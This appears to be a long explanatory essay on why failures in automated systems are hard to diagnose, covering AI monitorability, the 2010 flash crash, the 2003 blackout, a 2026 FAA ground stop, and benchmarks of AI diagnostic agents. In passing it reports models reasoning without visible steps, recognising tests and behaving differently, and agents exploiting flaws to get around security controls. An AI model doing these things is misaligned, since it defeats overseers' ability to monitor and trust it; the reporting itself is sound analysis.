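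On 2 December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, similarly reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

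The institute measured how hard a mathematics problem a model could solve without writing down any steps. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty, and a model that can work without writing down its steps may still do so. But an investigator can no longer assume that a model wrote down the important steps of a difficult decision, because it may not have needed to.

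### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Even a perfect explanation of each program may not explain what the programs do together. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered in about 36 minutes. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was almost 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. Some shares briefly sold for a cent and others for $100,000. The two federal market regulators published their joint report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, on 30 September, nearly five months later. The report describes automated trading but does not attribute the crash to AI.

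In their account, a mutual fund company started a program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program followed a simple rule. It aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. An automatic five-second halt in futures trading then stopped the fall in that market.

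A simplified calculation shows how the combination could become unstable. If the program sells one contract and traders resell it ten times, that makes 11 trades, and the program responds by selling 9% of that number, or 0.99 further contracts. With eleven resales the figure is 1.08, so each sale leads to more than one other. This is the same threshold as *r* = 1 in a cascade, but an engineer would not find it in the selling program or in any trader's software alone, because it depends on both.

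Regulators had detailed trading records and knew the selling program's rule, but people still disagreed about the cause. CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed that the big sale was to blame. In 2015 American prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation in 2016. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin nevertheless concluded in a 2017 study that his orders were unlikely to have caused the crash.

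In a paper published the same year, Kirilenko and colleagues analysed the regulators' records and found that the high-frequency traders had not changed their pattern of trading when prices fell. Their programs apparently did much the same as on the three previous days, but the result was very different. Part of the disagreement is therefore about what to call a cause: the large sale, Sarao's orders, or a market in which either could do so much damage.

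The pumping station could fail in a similar way. Suppose one controller closes valves when pressure is high, and another slows the pumps when flow is low, to save electricity. A valve closes, the flow drops, the pumps slow down and the pressure falls. The valve then opens, the pumps speed up, and the cycle repeats. Each controller passes its own tests because the fault exists only when they run together. If both are trained networks, the engineer has to understand two opaque systems and how they interact.

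Gazos and colleagues argue that adding AI can make even a well-understood system more complex in this way. But they suggest that AI might also loosen tight coupling, because a controller that adapts to new conditions does not have to follow one fixed sequence. Depending on the system, adding AI could improve or reduce overall safety.

### Reliability without explanation

Operators already depend on many things that nobody can fully explain. The philosopher Alex John London made this argument about medicine in a 2019 essay, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, because experience showed that it was effective. Power stations also rely on human operators, even though people cannot always explain their own actions correctly. Williams and Yampolskiy cite experiments on patients whose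 brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. The left hemisphere confidently produced false explanations for actions that the right had started.

The argument holds if the failure rates are known. A hospital is better off with a valve controller that nobody can explain and that makes one dangerous mistake in a million decisions than with a perfectly clear one that makes a thousand times as many. But the first figure is hard to establish. To be 95% confident that a controller fails less than once in a million decisions, engineers need about three million trials without a failure, which would take almost six years at one decision a minute. A simulator is much faster, but it measures reliability only under the conditions its builders thought to include. If they too assumed that pump 3 was always running, three million successful trials would not reveal the fault.

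Testing is even harder for the most capable language models, because they may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic's plain-language descriptions of models' internal states contained signs that a model had recognised a test, even when its written reasoning did not mention it.

The comparison with aspirin also has a limit. An old drug trial remains useful because human bodies change slowly, but a supplier can replace an AI model overnight. As Barez and colleagues note, earlier test results then describe a system that is no longer running. Every copy of a network also has the same weights, so the copies can all make the same mistake at once, whereas human operators make different mistakes at different times.

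The staff at the pumping station could have managed that night without an explanation, as long as they knew which controller to switch off. A simple mechanical lock that kept the hospital's last open valve from closing would have protected the hospital whatever the reason for the command. But suppose the company runs the same controller at 40 other stations and must decide by morning whether to leave them on. If the fault is two swapped digits, the company can correct every copy. If the fault is somewhere among five million weights, the company does not know which station will next meet the conditions that trigger it, and may have to switch off all 40 or accept the risk.

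## How operators find the cause of a failure, and when they cannot

Staff can switch off a faulty controller only if they know which one it is. In a large network, they usually have to work that out from gauges, alarms and telephone calls while the failure is still spreading. Sometimes the readings don't contain enough information to identify it.

### A test for whether a fault can be found

Control engineers have an exact definition of diagnosability, which Meera Sampath and colleagues set out in *Diagnosability of Discrete-Event Systems* (1995) for systems that move between separate states, such as a valve that is either open or shut. A history of such a system is a sequence of events. Operators can observe some of these events, such as commands and alarms, but not others, including the fault.

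A fault is diagnosable if there is a number *n* such that, once the fault and at least *n* further events have happened, every history that fits the observations contains the fault. In symbols, let *s* be any history that ends with the fault, *t* any continuation of it with at least *n* events, and *P* the operation of deleting the events that nobody can observe. Then for every possible history *w*:

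if *P*(*w*) = *P*(*st*), then *w* contains the fault.

Operators can diagnose a fault without knowing exactly what happened, as long as the fault occurs in every sequence of events that fits the readings. But a fault counts as diagnosable only if they can always detect it within a fixed number of events after it occurs. A fault that they nearly always detect within ten events, but that can occasionally stay hidden forever, is not diagnosable.

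Suppose a computer alternately opens and closes a relief valve, and the valve sticks open. At first the operators see only the computer's commands. Later they add a flow meter, which shows after each closing command whether anything is still passing through the valve.

| Run | Commands only | Commands and flow meter |
|---|---|---|
| Valve works | open, close, open, close | open, close, *dry*, open, close, *dry* |
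| Valve sticks after first opening | open, close, open, close | open, close, *flow*, open, close, *flow* |

The commands are identical in both runs forever, so no value of *n* is large enough. Even a more experienced operator or a faster computer could not tell the runs apart. With the meter, *n* is 2. The next closing command and the reading after it are enough, because "flow" after a closing command appears only in histories where the valve has stuck.

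During the Three Mile Island accident, operators had little evidence of whether a relief valve had closed. The presidential commission on the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, reported in 1979 that the control-room light for the valve showed only whether the command to close had been sent. The operators also had a high temperature reading from the pipe beyond the valve. But the valve had been leaking before the accident, so they were used to a hot pipe, and the reading was consistent with either a closed valve that leaked or a valve stuck open.

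Sensors can fail too. If the flow meter can stick at "dry", a run with a stuck valve and a stuck meter looks the same as a healthy one, and the fault is no longer diagnosable. The definition also measures delay in events rather than time, so a fault can count as diagnosable even if the evidence arrives after the damage. And it covers only faults that someone has included in the model.

Engineers can apply the test to a design before building it. Shengbing Jiang and colleagues published a method in 2001 that pairs a faulty run of the model with a healthy one and checks whether both could keep giving the same readings forever. If they could, the design needs another sensor. The method is hard to apply to large systems because the number of joint states grows quickly. Twenty parts that can each be on or off have 1,048,576 joint states, and each extra part doubles that number.

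### The race between diagnosis and harm

Even when the readings are good enough, a technician has to search through the possible explanations. If one of 20 components has failed, there are 20 possibilities. If two have failed together, there are 190, and if three have, there are 1,140. At a minute each, checking them would take 20 minutes for single faults, a little over three hours for pairs and 19 hours for triples. Testing the components one at a time does not avoid this search, because in a system accident each may work properly until it operates alongside the others.

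Good instruments make the search much shorter. If every measurement rules out half the remaining possibilities, five measurements are enough to search the 20 single faults, and 11 are enough to search all 1,350 singles, pairs and triples. At five minutes a measurement, the first search takes 25 minutes and the second takes 55. Few real measurements divide the possibilities so evenly, and technicians often cannot switch off parts of a live system to see what changes.

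Diagnosis prevents harm only if

time to detect + time to isolate + time to disconnect < time until the harm spreads.

Tight coupling reduces the time operators have to find a fault before it spreads, and interactive complexity increases the time they need. This is one way to see why Perrow worried about systems with both. Small delays can matter a lot. Suppose a fault starts at one site and the number of affected sites doubles every ten minutes. Staff who disconnect the source after half an hour have eight sites to repair. After an hour they have 64, and after an hour and a half they have 512.

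In the Iberian blackout, operators had 24 seconds, far too little to diagnose anything. In other failures, they have an hour to find the cause but do not know they have that long.

### The silent alarm of 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in eight American states and Ontario. AI played no part in it. The *Final Report* of the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, published in April 2004, traced the start of the blackout to northern Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy had not noticed that its alarms had stopped working.

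The alarm software in FirstEnergy's control room stopped working at 2:14 p.m. and gave no sign of it. The operators relied on it to warn them when a line disconnected or a voltage went out of range, so they took the silence to mean that the grid was in order. In the terms of the definition, the silence was consistent with two histories, one in which the grid was healthy and one in which the alarm software had failed.

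FirstEnergy's computer staff learned of a problem before the operators did. The main alarm server failed at 2:41, and a backup automatically took over. The alarm program was still stalled when it moved to the backup, which failed 13 minutes later. By 3:08 the staff had restarted both servers and could see that they were running, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again.

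Between 3:05 and 3:42, three main transmission lines sagged into trees and disconnected, although each was carrying less than its rated load. Other companies called FirstEnergy's operators about strange readings, but the operators' own screens showed nothing wrong, and they believed the screens for too long. The regional coordinator, MISO, had its own software for estimating the state of the grid and might have corrected them. But an analyst had turned off the software's automatic runs while he fixed a data problem, and had forgotten to turn them back on.

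A fourth line, Sammis–Star, disconnected just before 4:06, and the cascade that followed was largely over in about seven minutes. The task force found that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before that line failed might have prevented the blackout. FirstEnergy had an hour to do this after the first of the three earlier lines disconnected, which was plenty of time, but its operators did not know they had limited time to act.

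Finding the fault in the alarm software took about eight weeks, according to Kevin Poulsen's article *Tracking the blackout bug* (2004). When two parts of the program wrote to the same data at the same moment, they corrupted it, and the alarm program went into an endless loop. This could happen only within a window of milliseconds, and engineers at GE Energy, which made the software, could reproduce the failure only after they slowed the program down. A GE manager told Poulsen that customers had run the software for a total of more than three million hours without encountering the bug.

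Reconstructing the blackout was slow because the clocks on many recorders did not agree. A cascade produces thousands of alarms and records, and investigators need to know the order in which they occurred. The task force recommended that grid companies install recorders with synchronised clocks.

### What automation leaves to people

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described the position of FirstEnergy's operators twenty years earlier, in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which is to watch the machine and take over when it cannot handle a situation. People are bad at watching, because hardly anyone can stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Designers therefore add alarms, and Bainbridge asked who would notice when the alarm system was not working.

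Taking over from automation is hard because skill fades without use. Suppose operators in a control room used to handle 200 faults a year by hand, and automation now handles 198 of them. The two it cannot handle are probably among the hardest. If five crews share the shifts, each crew meets such a fault about once in two and a half years. A more capable controller, whether or not it uses AI, would leave crews fewer faults to handle and even less practice.

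An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that staff in process plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has been watching a quiet screen, or has just been called in from another room, has to work this out during the emergency.

The control room was not necessarily safer when people handled all 200 faults, because they would have got some of the easy ones wrong. Airlines use simulators to keep pilots in practice, and grid companies can do the same. But a simulator can present only faults that its designers have thought of. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the most spending on operator training.

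### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The equipment involved in the American ground stop was more advanced than FirstEnergy's, and the outcome was much better. No aircraft crashed, and flights resumed the same evening. The ground stop began at a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas, where L3Harris, the contractor that owns and operates the FAA's telecommunications network, was replacing an old copper connection with fibre-optic cable and installing a new router.

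FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House committee on 1 December that technicians had first tried to install the router on 21 October and failed, MPR News reported. They came back on 13 November, but the router still would not configure properly because of a fault in the main fibre line that the technician did not know about. According to the Associated Press in *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026), Bedford testified that the technician "ultimately forced it through", which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line.

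The flood amounted to about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second. Modern equipment could easily handle that, but much of the network dates from the 1980s. According to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop*, the trouble began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude, began to lose radar and radio signals intermittently, on both main and backup lines. At 3:54 the FAA ordered every departing flight to stay on the ground, with roughly 3,500 already in the air, according to ABC News' *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026). It lifted the order at 8:15. The order lasted four hours and 21 minutes, and the "five hours" in many reports is closer to the time between the first signs of trouble and the lifting of the order.

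Controllers noticed the failure within minutes because their screens flickered, but isolating it took most of the evening. An intermittent fault is hard to trace because a line may work normally when tested, and here the symptoms appeared in 17 places, mostly far from Arkansas. A second source, a router that L3Harris had installed in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier, was also malfunctioning, and the network became stable once the company had blocked both sites, according to *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026). The Amarillo router had not caused any groundings in those three weeks, so the flood from El Dorado may have set off its malfunction, though officials have not explained the link.

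A failure is harder to trace when it has two sources instead of one. If both have to be blocked before the network recovers, a technician who blocks only El Dorado may see little improvement and conclude that El Dorado is not a source. Silverman (2026) reported in *FAA must rethink when upgrades are made after nationwide ground stop* that the FAA afterwards disabled the broadcasting function on 69 routers of this kind. A technician looking for two sources among 69 routers would have 2,346 possible pairs to consider.

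Operators can often narrow such a list fastest by asking what changed that day. At the FAA, that question may have been hard to answer. According to Silverman, a September report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FAA was managing 11,389 separate project schedules without combining them. The auditors worried that badly timed work would disrupt air traffic, but a combined schedule would also help someone looking for the source of a flood.

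Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said the stop could have ended sooner if L3Harris had found the router faster, and later said the company's technicians in Arkansas lacked adequate equipment to monitor the network. He has reasons to stress the contractor's part, since his own department was supposed to oversee the work, though he conceded to senators that its oversight had been too weak. L3Harris has since promised to invest in "enhanced monitoring, detection and resolution of technical issues", which suggests the criticism had some basis.

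An earlier failure during the same kind of work delayed 820 flights in 2009, when a technician from Harris, which later merged into L3Harris, set up a router incorrectly, according to Funk (2026) of the Associated Press in *DOT's Duffy said ground stop might have been shorter if L3Harris had*.

### How good the router's record was

Funk reported that technicians had installed the same router model in 68 earlier projects, and that investigators wanted to know why the one in El Dorado had behaved differently. A day before Funk's article, the Associated Press reported in *FAA temporarily stops router installations connected to air travel stoppage* (2026) that the Amarillo router "also went haywire". If the 69 disabled routers were the one in El Dorado and the 68 installed before it, Amarillo was among the 68, and at most 67 of those installations had gone well. Several outlets have repeated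 Funk's figure as 68 installations without trouble.

Larger numbers in the coverage count other things. Duffy said crews had done similar work thousands of times, but he meant moving lines from copper to fibre in general. Democrats on the Senate Commerce Committee believed that 400 of more than 3,600 new routers were already in place, but that count may include other models.

Even if all 68 installations had succeeded, that would not have ruled out a failure rate of one in 50, which would still give a 25% chance of 68 successes in a row. Installations are also not independent trials under the same conditions. El Dorado had a faulty fibre line, and a test at a site with a sound line would not have shown how the router would behave with a faulty one.

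### Four accounts of one failure

Duffy told reporters on the evening of the stop that officials were "still working on the details of what went wrong today", according to WOND Radio's *Timeline of the FAA nationwide ground stop* (2026). Unnamed sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and a crash, but the later official accounts do not repeat this explanation. Kite's *FAA ground stop* (2026) reported that by Sunday, engineers were testing the routers from both sites with help from the FBI and the equipment makers Juniper and Cisco.

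Several detailed explanations appeared, but only after 17 days. L3Harris published its account on 30 November (L3Harris, 2026), and Bedford and Duffy testified on the next two days. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which owns Juniper, responded through the trade publication CRN in Burke's (2026) article *L3Harris Technologies*.

| Who | Explanation |
|---|---|
| L3Harris | Two types of router were incompatible, and the change from copper to fibre made this worse |
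| Bedford, FAA | Bad installation and configuration, a flawed fibre line, and a design flaw that appeared only when three elements combined |
| Duffy, Department of Transportation | L3Harris configured the router wrongly, which created a loop of data, and monitored the network inadequately |
| HPE | The device did exactly what its installer had configured it to do, and it is not a router |

HPE's point about the name depends partly on how the product is classified. Its chief executive, Antonio Neri, described the product as a simple bridge between old telephone-style circuits and modern data networks. A source told Burke and Narcisi that it also has a multicast feature, which sends the same message to many receivers (*FAA Stops Installation of HPE Juniper Routers In Wake Of Ground Stop*, 2026).

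The disagreement is over whether the settings were wrong or the equipment could not work together even with reasonable settings. L3Harris has asked "the router manufacturer" for a software change, and HPE says it is not that manufacturer. The older routers on the network came from Cisco, which did not reply to Burke's questions. If the request went to Cisco, L3Harris and HPE could both be right. In that account, which nobody has confirmed, the new device followed its settings and the old routers reacted badly to what it sent.

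Engineers could probably find out which explanation is better by connecting the same two types of equipment through a similarly faulty line in a laboratory, first with the settings from El Dorado and then with the settings the design called for. A flood only with the El Dorado settings would favor Duffy's version, while a flood with both would favor L3Harris's. The Associated Press reported in November that the tests were taking place at L3Harris's headquarters, which leaves the evidence with a company that has a great deal at stake. According to Burke, its contract to upgrade the FAA's network is worth $1.7 billion and could grow to $3.5 billion.

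On 2 December the Department of Transportation asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris. ABC News reported in *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators that* (2026) that Duffy's memo mentioned "potential misrepresentations" about testing, installation and monitoring. L3Harris welcomed the investigation and disputed Duffy's claim that it had failed to hand over network test logs. Investigators will presumably need those logs to decide which account is right.

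### Counting the cancelled flights

Published figures for the flights affected range from under 4,000 to nearly 20,000, mostly because they measure different things. The tracking site FlightAware had counted 3,719 cancellations by 7 p.m. on the Friday, and more followed over the weekend because aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. Silverman gives the FAA's total as about 12,462 cancellations, 9,082 of them by major airlines. Burke's "nearly 10,000" may be the 9,082 figure rounded up.

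Reuters reported more than 18,000 "disrupted" flights and 1.5 million passengers in The Straits Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in FAA ground stop* (2026). The flight count evidently includes some delays but not all of them, because the FAA's cancellations plus the 10,218 delays FlightAware had recorded by Friday evening come to more than 22,000. Richardson (2026), *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure caused nationwide ground*, gives the highest count of cancellations, "nearly 20,000", but probably counts disrupted flights as cancelled.

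The FAA's count of 12,462 is the best figure for cancellations, but the agency cautioned that the ground stop did not directly cause all of them. Airlines cancel some flights every weekend. The investment firm Bernstein estimated the cost to the four largest U.S. airlines at $345 million.

### Service first, explanation later

No published explanation of the ground stop involves AI, but the incident shows how hard failures can be to diagnose even without it. Engineers could take these devices to a laboratory and read their settings line by line, yet after 19 days the contractor, the manufacturer and the government still disagreed. If a trained model had sent the messages, engineers would also have had to work out why it sent them, which might not have been possible.

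But part of the delay had little to do with technology, because a company that may lose a contract has reason to be guarded about what it says. It would have the same reason if the faulty part were a neural network. Better methods for looking inside AI systems would not solve this problem, but an independent investigator with a right to see the logs might.

Flights resumed long before any of this was settled, because the technicians needed to know only where the flood was coming from, not why. They blocked two sites, disabled one function on the other new routers and kept using 25-year-old routers. This worked because the FAA could manage for a while without the new equipment. If the flood had come from something all 22 centres needed to operate, disconnecting it would also have kept the aircraft on the ground.

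The FAA needs to know the cause to decide when it can start installing routers again. It has converted about 3,700 copper connections to fibre and has about 1,500 left. Duffy told senators that "this particular incident will not happen again", which is believable as long as the broadcasting function stays off, but Bedford said the FAA was still searching the network for other design flaws. If the technician's settings were to blame, installation can resume once someone checks each installer's work. If the two kinds of router are incompatible, even a careful installer could cause the same flood, so the FAA has to wait for new software.

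## Whether AI can do the diagnosing

Technicians needed most of an evening to find the two sites behind the ground stop. In 2003, nobody at FirstEnergy connected the failed alarm servers with the strange readings that other companies were reporting. Software that could read server logs, grid measurements and notes of phone calls together might have made that connection in minutes. AI can read far more records than any operator, and far faster, which is the best argument against the idea that it makes failures impossible to diagnose.

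### How an agent investigates

An investigating agent is a language model with tools for searching a system's records. When an alarm arrives, the agent looks for parts of the system that are behaving oddly and guesses at a cause. It then searches for records that would support the guess or rule it out, and tries other guesses until one explanation is left or time runs out. Finally, it gives a person its conclusion and the evidence.

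*Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how several diagnostic programs handled one failure in an online shop made up of many small programs, including "cart" and "inventory". A routing fault stopped cart's requests from reaching any running copy of inventory. Cart produced errors that customers could see, while inventory, which received no requests, produced none.

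An agent using GPT-6 Luna, a mid-tier OpenAI model, found the cause in 31 steps and did better than other programs did on the same records. It counted failed calls and saw that the cart service had a problem. It then searched the logs and found 1,291 lines in which cart had failed to connect to the inventory service. To test that lead, it checked inventory's own traffic, which had dropped from about 1,450 requests a minute to none, and it named inventory as the cause.

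| Program | How it searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FoA (language model) | Followed a fixed procedure that did not include reading logs | Blamed cart |
| mABC (language model) | Followed the chain of calls and checked the calls each program received | Blamed cart |
| NSigma (statistics only) | Ranked measurements by how far they had risen | Put inventory's request count second to last of 373 |

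As at FirstEnergy, the important clue was an absence of signals. The successful agent found it because the model could choose what to look up next.

### Scores on recorded failures

Researchers usually test such agents on records of failures whose causes they already know. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 335 failures from a telecom database, a bank and an online market, with 68 gigabytes of records. An agent had to name the faulty component, the time the fault began, the reason for it, or some combination of these, and got no credit if any part of its answer was wrong. The best model tested, Claude 3.5, solved only 11.34% of the cases, using an agent built for the purpose. A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 34.9%, according to LLM Stats' *OpenRCA* leaderboard. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) reports that the original agent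 often left some files unread and tended to settle on the first anomaly it found.

By October 2026, the best agents were much better. Bi and colleagues tested 90 failures from eight public collections. With three mid-tier models, simple set-ups that left the investigation to the model ranked the right component first in 65% to 77% of cases on average. Published diagnostic agents with more fixed procedures did so in 16% to 53% of cases, and methods without language models in 6% to 39%. The best combination, GPT-6.1 Sol running in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, was right in 80 of the 90 cases. Each case cost about 26 cents and took less than five minutes. A simpler set-up with the same model was right in 77 cases and took 45 seconds for each.

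Better models explain only part of the rise from 11% to 89%, because the newer test uses different cases and requires only naming the component. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) is stricter. An agent scores zero on an incident if it misses any cause, and loses marks for each component it wrongly names, so naming one true cause and one false one scores 50%. The best score was 47% in May 2026 and had reached 56.2% by late November, according to Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*. Longer investigations did not help in the May results. One model averaged 83 steps and scored 30%, while another averaged 31 steps and scored 46%.

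Agents are also better at isolating a fault than at explaining it. *OpenRCA 2.0* (Fang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 500 cases. The agents correctly named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases, but connected it to the symptoms by a verified chain of causes in only 61.5%. They named exactly the right set of causes in 20.7%. An operator who only needs to know what to disconnect may not need a full explanation, but a company deciding whether its other sites are safe probably does.

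*Beyond Fault Localization* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looks for the causes of wrong answers across 5,000 investigations. Agents overlooked evidence, misread it or drew conclusions without it. In one case, the agent reached the faulty service but never looked at its measurements, then went back to the symptom and blamed a service affected by the fault. Extra checks aimed at these mistakes raised accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, so at least some of the mistakes are fixable.

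### Amazon's account of its own agent

In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, the Amazon developer Somarouthu (2026) describes an AI agent investigating an incident in his team's live system, which carries requests from Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product, to the models behind it. At 2:33 on a Sunday morning, an alarm went off because one model's responses were stopping partway through. The agent posted a diagnosis and a recommended next step 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The engineer on call read the post and replied with one sentence.

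The diagnosis was useful but incomplete, because it attributed the stalled responses to "either a production bug or capacity scaling" and the engineer had to decide which to pursue. The agent has read-only access to Amazon's accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read data. It links each claim it posts to the query that produced it, so an engineer can check the evidence without repeating the whole search.

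An investigation a week earlier is perhaps more impressive. Errors seemed to affect every part of the service for one model. The agent matched each error to the record of where the request had gone and found that 96.5% came from just two groups of servers. This led to the discovery of a latent bug in another system. Somarouthu thinks an engineer could have done the same work, but not on a weekend night during an incident.

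The company is reporting on its own product, and a few successes that it chose to publish can't show how often the agent is wrong. Somarouthu mentions that engineers made hundreds of corrections over thousands of runs, but that isn't an error rate either, because a correction could concern anything from a false diagnosis to a minor detail. The team feeds each correction into all later investigations, so a mistaken one would spread to all of them. Somarouthu acknowledges that the part of the system that collects these lessons once accepted whatever text was waiting.

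### Hochstein's warning

Amazon's agent leaves the repair to people. But Boris Tane argues that agents should respond to alarms first, fix what they can and call a person only for something new, and he has founded a company on this idea. The software reliability writer Lorin Hochstein answered him in August 2026. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) argues that an agent on call is a control system, because operations work consists of taking actions to keep a system healthy.

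Hochstein's argument starts from Ashby's Law, a principle from the study of control systems that says a controller needs to be more complex the more states it has to handle. An agent is complex enough to deal with many kinds of trouble, but that complexity also makes its behaviour hard to predict. He cites security incidents at OpenAI and Hugging Face, in which agents pursuing their goals exploited unknown software flaws to get around security controls. A colleague who did that would seem unreasonable. He expects agents to become harder to predict as they become more capable, and no more human in their behaviour.

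Hochstein accepts that agents will repair many failures successfully. He worries about the failure they cannot handle, where an agent tries a repair, makes matters worse and tries again. People who join late have to understand the original fault, the agent's changes and whatever the agent is still doing. Suppose the agent has tried five repairs, each of which may have helped, done nothing or broken something else. The engineer who takes over then faces 243 possible combinations of effects, in addition to the original fault. A good log would list the five repairs but might not show what each one did.

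This is a forecast, and Hochstein documents no case of it. But simpler automation has already done something similar. Microsoft's traffic controller spread the outage of November 2026 by repeating an action that normally prevented outages. Engineers could at least read the controller's rules afterwards. Companies are also moving in the direction Tane wants. Stevens (2026) reports in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* that NeuBird has released a product that puts an agent in charge of the response and brings in people when it needs their judgement.

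### Failures without a known answer

Test builders exclude many of the hardest cases. Bi and colleagues screened 542 recorded failures and rejected 194, including some with several faults at once and 56 whose records contained no detectable evidence of the fault. Reading records faster does not help when a faulty system and a healthy one produce the same readings. Xu and colleagues dropped 77 of 412 cases for reasons including missing data and causes that engineers could not find in the records. These exclusions are sensible because a test needs known answers, but if Bi and colleagues' 56 cases were restored and an agent could solve none of them, a score of 89% on the accepted cases would fall to about 77%.

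Agents have also done worse on some kinds of live failure. In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) created 90 failures in running systems and added minor disturbances as distractions. Agents using models such as GPT-5.4 diagnosed between 38.1% and 72.6% of the failures and repaired between 40.4% and 78.5%. The best repair score is higher than the best diagnosis score, probably because an agent can sometimes restore a service without understanding what went wrong. Results dropped sharply when the fault lay in the hardware or operating system rather than in the application. When two faults occurred together, the agents tended to find only part of the problem.

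*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) made the task harder still by injecting about 60 faults into a live system over an hour, with around six active at a time. Nobody told the agent when a fault had begun. It had to group related alarms, locate each fault and repair it within the four to twelve minutes before the researchers removed it. Each of these three stages counted for a third of the score. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and almost no repairs were finished in time. The faults were much more frequent than in normal operation, and newer models would probably do better. But a cascade also produces overlapping faults and leaves little time to repair them.

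All of these tests use computer services. Some of the recorded failures come from banking and telecom software, but none comes from a power grid or a waterworks, which may have far fewer instruments than a data centre. Investigators could not explain two of the disconnections in the Iberian blackout, and an AI agent could not have explained them either if nobody had recorded the necessary data. The tests also leave out faults inside trained models. An agent could probably tell from the command log that the pumping station's controller had closed the wrong valve, but not why.

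Hosting the agent independently does not make it better at diagnosing new failures. Read-only access keeps a bad guess from doing direct harm and does not slow the diagnosis. Human approval helps if the person knows something the agent does not, for example, that a crew is working on a line that day. But when a failure is new, the person may have to repeat much of the investigation, which uses up most of the time the agent saved.

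### When the agent goes down too

An agent needs electricity, a network, a model and access to the records, and the failure it is investigating may be in any of these. Amazon's agent runs on Kiro's command-line tool, and Somarouthu's team runs the path that carries that tool's requests, so the agent presumably depends on the service it investigates. It worked that Sunday because only one model was having problems. If the whole path had stopped, the team would have lost the agent at the same time as the service.

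Independent hosting is the right remedy here. The operator keeps a second agent on separate machines, with its own power, network and logins, and continuously copies the records there. Without these copies, the agent would have nothing to read. Keeping the agent running all the time costs money, but it means almost no delay in an emergency, when starting it from nothing could take longer than the diagnosis.

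A second supplier may rent the same cloud as the first, so a cautious operator might run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. In May 2026 that would probably have been less accurate, since the best such model scored 40% on ITBench-AA and the best model overall scored 47%. Limiting the AI to read-only access doesn't reduce the dependence on a shared cloud. Requiring human approval can make it worse if the engineer needs the failed network to log in and approve anything.

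### Confident mistakes

At Three Mile Island, operators misdiagnosed the problem and so cut back the water that the core needed. An AI agent could make the same kind of mistake, and asking it again is a poor check. *Jev-Driven SRE Diagnosis* (Su, Pial and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that gathers evidence by fixed rules and uses a model called Jev to choose among possible causes. The program tried to diagnose each of 21 faults five times and passed 76.2% of the 105 attempts, in a median time of 14.6 seconds. It passed all five attempts on 16 faults and failed all five on the other 5 faults, so rerunning a failed diagnosis never gave the right answer.

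More capable models may also give fewer warnings of this kind. When Bi and colleagues ran agents three times on each case, those using the weaker model, Luna, solved about a third of the cases on some attempts but not others. For the stronger model, Sol, the figure was 7% to 8%. Sol was right more often, but a second run was less likely to reveal its mistakes. Amazon's team puts hard questions to models from three companies and treats disagreement as a reason to gather more evidence. Agreement is less reassuring, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes.

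An agent with read-only access cannot carry out a harmful repair itself, but an engineer who believes its diagnosis still can. Every repair also has to wait for a person, including the many that would have been right. Requiring approval causes the same delay, even if the agent can then carry out the repair itself. Suppose an agent is wrong 13% of the time, a reviewer catches half of its mistakes and each review takes ten minutes. Reviews then shorten outages on average only if a wrong repair would add more than about two and a half hours. Restarting the wrong server rarely adds that much time, but a bad change sent to every site easily could. The reviewer also has to check each diagnosis carefully, which is hard in the middle of the night after fifty correct ones in a row.

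Vendors advertise speeds that leave no time for human review. In an interview that Stevens reported, NeuBird's president said that its agent could build a security patch and help install it "in a matter of milliseconds to seconds", with the customer's approval. Nobody can read a proposed change in milliseconds, so either the customer approves whole classes of changes in advance or the figure excludes the time spent waiting for approval.

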